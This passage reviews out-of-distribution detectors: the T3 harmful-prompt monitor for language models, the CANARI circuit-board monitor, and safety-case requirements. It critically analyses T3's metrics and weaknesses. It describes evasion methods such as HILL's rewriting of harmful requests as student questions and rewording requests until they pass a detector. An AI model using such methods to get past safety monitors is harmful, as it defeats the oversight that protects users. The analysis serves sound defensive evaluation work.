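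T3 uses three text encoders, which are neural networks that each turn a prompt into a feature vector, and it scales every vector to length one. For each encoder, it places a ball centred on every safe prompt and extending to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe prompts. The union of the balls estimates the support, as in Devroye and Wise's method, but T3's balls are larger where safe prompts are sparse.

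T3 also places a ball around each new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. It then computes four measures taken from *Forte* (2024), an earlier detector for images.

| Count | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the new prompt lies in any safe prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of safe prompts' balls that contain the new prompt, divided by kn |
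| Recall | Share of the safe prompts that lie in the new prompt's ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any safe prompt, otherwise 0 |

Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero. T3 therefore has two counts per encoder, density and recall, and a yes-or-no version of each, precision and coverage.

For example, suppose the safe set is the six pump readings (0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8), k = 1, and new readings of 1.5, 4 and 9.5 arrive together. The balls around the six safe readings all have radius 1. The ball around the new reading of 4 has radius 2.5, its distance to 1.5.

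| New reading | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

If another faulty reading, 4.1, arrives in the same batch, the ball around 4 shrinks to a radius of 0.1 and contains no safe readings. The recall and coverage for 4 both fall to zero, although that reading hasn't changed.

With three encoders, each prompt gets 12 numbers. To learn which values are normal, T3 splits the safe prompts randomly into two halves, so no prompt is compared with itself. It then fits a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of several Gaussians) or a one-class SVM to the safe prompts' numbers. A new prompt's score depends on how unusual its 12 numbers are under the fitted model.

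The method thus uses a support estimate to produce the inputs to a density score. The density score works in 12 dimensions, whereas a single encoder's vector can have 1,024. The method also penalizes rare topics less than a KDE does. Because the balls are wider where safe prompts are sparse, a safe prompt on a rare topic can lie in as many balls as one on a common topic.

Recall compares safe prompts with new ones, which a density estimate for safe data alone can't do. Ganguly and colleagues show that, in large samples, recall is roughly proportional to the density of safe prompts divided by the density of new prompts at the same point. Unlike a density, this ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but T3 needs a batch of new prompts to estimate it.

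### Results and error rates

The paper's main measure is FPR95, which it defines as the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval and Davidson, two sets of offensive and hateful posts, the one-class SVM version of T3 scored 2.0% and 3.5%. The text compares these with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline", which is DuoGuard, a safety classifier. However, the paper's own table shows better scores of 51.7% and 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service.

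Some of the published figures fit only the reverse definition of FPR95. In one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, the reported error was 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, the reported error was 22.17%, or 133 out of 600. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful texts that T3 accepts when it accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, T3 misses 2.0% of the OffensEval posts and wrongly flags 5% of the safe prompts.

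The table gives these error rates in percent. The last three columns are sets of harmful requests to AI assistants.

| Detector | OffensEval | Davidson | AdvBench | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, one-class SVM | 2.0 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 2.5 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 67.0 | 81.4 |
| Perspective API | 51.7 | 10.7 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 73.8 |
| DuoGuard | 75.2 | 61.7 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 78.1 |
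| kNN distance | 90.0 | 94.3 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 100 |

The kNN and Mahalanobis distances were almost useless at this threshold. Their AUROCs on AdvBench were 0.42 and 0.27, so harmful requests usually scored as more familiar than safe prompts. The choice of safe set may partly explain this. In a separate demonstration with safe prompts from Alpaca alone, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 on the six toxicity benchmarks with the mixed safe set.

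T3's advantage depends heavily on the two counts that use other new prompts. On four data sets, T3 had error rates between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four counts, but between 21% and 35% with only precision and density. When Ganguly and colleagues used larger encoders, T3's error on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. They take these results as evidence for T3 because most rival detectors still had errors above 90%, but the rise means that an operator can't assume a better encoder will make a better monitor.

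### Harm or genre

The safe texts are instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval and Davidson consist of social-media posts. Even a post that isn't hateful usually differs from a request to summarise an article in spelling, tone and purpose, so a detector that flagged every social-media post would do extremely well on these tests.

A simple control would be to run T3 on harmless posts from the same collections. Researchers built these collections to train classifiers that separate offensive posts from the rest, so harmless examples are available. If T3 flagged them as often as the hateful ones, its low error rates would reflect only the genre of the posts.

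The same doubt applies to the results in other languages. T3's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 on harmful prompts in 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute to a geometric pattern that harmful content shares across languages. But they compared those prompts with one general set of safe prompts rather than with harmless prompts in each language. T3 could have scored just as consistently by only flagging text unlike that safe set.

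In a further test on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts to assistants, the researchers counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or written in the style of an attack, so flagging a harmless prompt in that style counted as a correct detection. Even so, T3 missed 37% to 38% of the prompts counted as harmful in the part of the collection that people had labelled.

OR-Bench is a better test of whether T3 detects harm, because both its safe and its toxic prompts are requests to an assistant. The safe prompts sound risky, and language models often refuse them. T3 missed 22.2% of the toxic prompts with the Gaussian mixture and 25.2% with the one-class SVM. DuoGuard missed 43.5%, while Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, missed 14.8%. T3 can therefore detect some differences within a genre, but its error rate was about ten times as high as on OffensEval.

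For this test, the researchers trained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The results therefore don't show how often a detector trained on ordinary instructions would flag harmless prompts that sound risky. An operator could measure this by keeping the original 40,000 training prompts, setting the threshold on held-out prompts from the same sources, and counting how many safe OR-Bench prompts T3 flags. That number could be high, since T3 flags departures from its training data.

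### Harmful requests in ordinary wording

An attacker can also disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one. The HILL method rewrites harmful commands as questions from a student, such as a chemistry student who wants a reaction explained. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly and tested it on 46 HILL prompts. T3 missed two of them and had an AUROC of 0.98.

They suggest that harmful intent leaves unusual patterns in the wording. Another possibility is that the method used to produce all 46 prompts gave them a style that few Dolly prompts share. Rewriting harmless questions with the same method would help distinguish the two explanations. If T3 flagged those too, it would be detecting the student's phrasing.

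T3 did no better than chance when the safe and harmful texts were nearly the same. An Anthropic dataset pairs responses that people preferred with ones they rejected, and the two may differ by a single word. With the preferred responses as safe data, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, including classifiers trained on harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues blame the safe examples, some of which contain long lists of profanities, and conclude that T3 needs a carefully chosen safe set. However, the paper's appendix lists the same dataset among the sources of the main safe set, while the main text omits it.

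Careful selection can't solve every case. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may come from a careful parent or from someone planning to hurt people, and a detector that reads only the prompt must give both the same score. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every detector fails on some source of unfamiliar inputs, and attackers can search for one by rewording a request until it passes. Ganguly and colleagues recommend using T3 as a fast first check and sending borderline prompts to a slower system that reasons about intent.

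### Small batches in live use

The benchmarks contain up to 10,000 harmful texts each, so a harmful text usually has other harmful texts close to it. Its ball is then small and contains few safe prompts. In live use, a harmful prompt may be the only one in its batch. Its nearest neighbours are then safe prompts some distance away, so its ball is large and may contain many of them, like the ball around the single pump reading of 4.

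The expected recall for a safe prompt also depends on batch size. It is k/b in a batch of b prompts, so with k = 5 it is 0.16 in a batch of 32 but 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000. A model fitted to counts from one batch size would misjudge counts from the other. An operator might avoid both problems by comparing each new prompt with a large store of recent ones, but would have to test how well T3 detects harm that way.

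Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, where it checks text during generation and can stop a response partway through. They measured how this affected speed, but not how well it detected out-of-distribution text. With a check every 20 tokens (short pieces of text) and batches of 32 requests, generating responses to 5,000 prompts took 40.3 seconds instead of 38.0, an overhead of 6.0%. For 500 prompts, the overhead was 1.5%.

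The language model in that experiment had only 125 million parameters and generated text quickly, which left the checks little time to run in the background. The overhead might be lower with a larger model. But T3 compared each text with only 1,000 safe prompts, and using 40,000 would take longer.

### Circuit boards close to the edge

CANARI, a monitor that Billet and colleagues built for early failure prediction, looks for inputs that are still familiar but close to becoming anomalies. Its data comes from factories that make printed circuit boards. A test station sends current through each board at 10 to 2,000 points and measures the response. Engineers set limits for every measurement, and a board that exceeds any of them leaves the production line. Boards that only just pass may still fail later in production or after delivery.

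The researchers used eight types of board made in 2023, with about 8,400 to 60,000 boards of each type and 18 to 1,139 measurements per board. They included only boards that had passed the test. For each type, they used 1,150 boards for training, 4,600 for validation, and the rest for testing.

CANARI compresses the measurements to eight numbers with CLOE's encoder, then computes the Christoffel score at degrees 1 and 4. Since the score grows fastest with the degree outside the support, CANARI flags a board if the ratio of the degree-4 score to the degree-1 score exceeds

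$$\tau=\frac{\binom{8+4}{4}}{m}+c\,\sigma$$

Here m is the smallest degree-1 score among the validation boards, σ is the standard deviation of their ratios, and c is a multiplier the analyst chooses. The binomial coefficient, 495, is the average degree-4 score over the data, so the first term is an upper bound on the average ratio. The second term is a safety margin based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At c = 2, the inequality guarantees only that at most 25% of ordinary boards exceed the threshold. Choosing the threshold directly from the 4,600 validation ratios would control false alarms much more precisely.

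No one had recorded which passing boards later failed, so Billet and colleagues created artificial cases by altering 10% of the test boards. On each one, they moved the measurement for a random component close to its upper or lower limit, along with the measurements for the components wired to it. These altered boards may not all be near the edge of the data. If engineers set wide limits and real boards cluster tightly in the middle, a measurement near the limit is so far outside the usual range that an ordinary outlier detector could find it.

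The researchers graded CANARI by F1 and by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. CANARI averaged an F1 of 0.56 and an MCC of 0.55. The best alternative from CLOE, which flags boards that score above 50% of its usual outlier threshold, averaged 0.34 and 0.41. The researchers also tried 5% and 20%, and the results improved as the threshold rose, so a threshold above 50% might have done better still.

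CANARI's published results use the value of c with the highest MCC on each data set, a choice that requires labels. This made little difference, since fixing c at 2 for all eight data sets gives an average MCC of 0.54. The univariate Christoffel function had the highest average precision on ADBench but did much worse than CLOE inside CANARI. Its MCC was between 0.29 and 0.41 on three data sets, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 for CLOE, and numerical problems prevented its use on the other five.

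Billet and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but the two averages allow a rough estimate. A single detector with an F1 of 0.56 and an MCC of 0.55 on such data would catch about 44% of the altered boards and wrongly flag about 1.5% of the unaltered ones, or 150 in every 10,000. Some of those 150 may have real defects that no one has found.

The study also reports no lead time, the interval between a warning and the failure it predicts. Each board went through the test once, and the only real failures were two boards that failed that same test. Their scores grew faster with the degree than those of the boards CANARI flagged, which is consistent with flagged boards lying between ordinary boards and failures. To find out whether the warnings predict later failures, the manufacturer would have to follow flagged and unflagged boards through the rest of production and into use, and compare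 how many fail and when.

### What a safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers prepare one before deploying a system such as a driverless car, and maintain it while the system operates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews what a safety case requires of an OOD detector.

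Before anyone builds the detector, Hodge and colleagues want a measurable target, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, rather than a general demand for a "robust" detector. The target has to specify which class counts as positive. T3's published error rates would not meet this standard until its developers clarified whether 2.0% refers to safe prompts flagged or harmful prompts missed. CANARI would need separate rates for misses and false alarms, since F1 and MCC combine the two.

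The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the hazard. In a safety-critical system, a low miss rate matters more than a high AUROC, but too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time may not be good enough, because the remaining errors can cause serious accidents. Hodge and colleagues therefore call for redundant monitors.

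The safety case must also specify what happens after an alarm. A vehicle might hand control to a person or switch to a slower, simpler driving mode. T3's defined response is to stop generating text. For CANARI, the factory would still have to decide whether to retest, repair or scrap a flagged board.

An alarm is useful only if it arrives in time. Hodge and colleagues note that few papers on OOD detection report running times and that even fewer consider the worst case. T3's 6% figure is an average over a whole workload. Its scheduler may postpone the check when too few requests are ready to fill a batch, so a safety case would need a limit on the delay. CANARI does the same amount of computation for every board, so its worst case is easier to bound.

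Unfamiliar and unsafe are different properties, and a safety case has to deal with both. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should work equally well under black ones. A detector that responds to every visual difference would still raise an alarm, so they suggest that detectors ignore features irrelevant to the task. T3 may have the same weakness if it reacts to the style of a prompt.

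The opposite error is failing to flag an unsafe input because it is familiar. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the environment its safety case covers, or a European sign that is rare in its training data. A density score could flag both. But the car's classifier may also have failed to learn a sign that appears often in the training data. Neither a density score nor a support estimator would flag that sign, because it lies well inside the support, so the safety case needs separate tests of the classifier for such failures.

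Finally, the environment changes during the system's life, either suddenly, as when the lighting fails in a warehouse, or slowly, as when crops grow around a farm robot. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to track gradual shifts in the data as well as single unusual inputs. After a shift, engineers may have to retrain both the model and its detector, and then revise the safety case.
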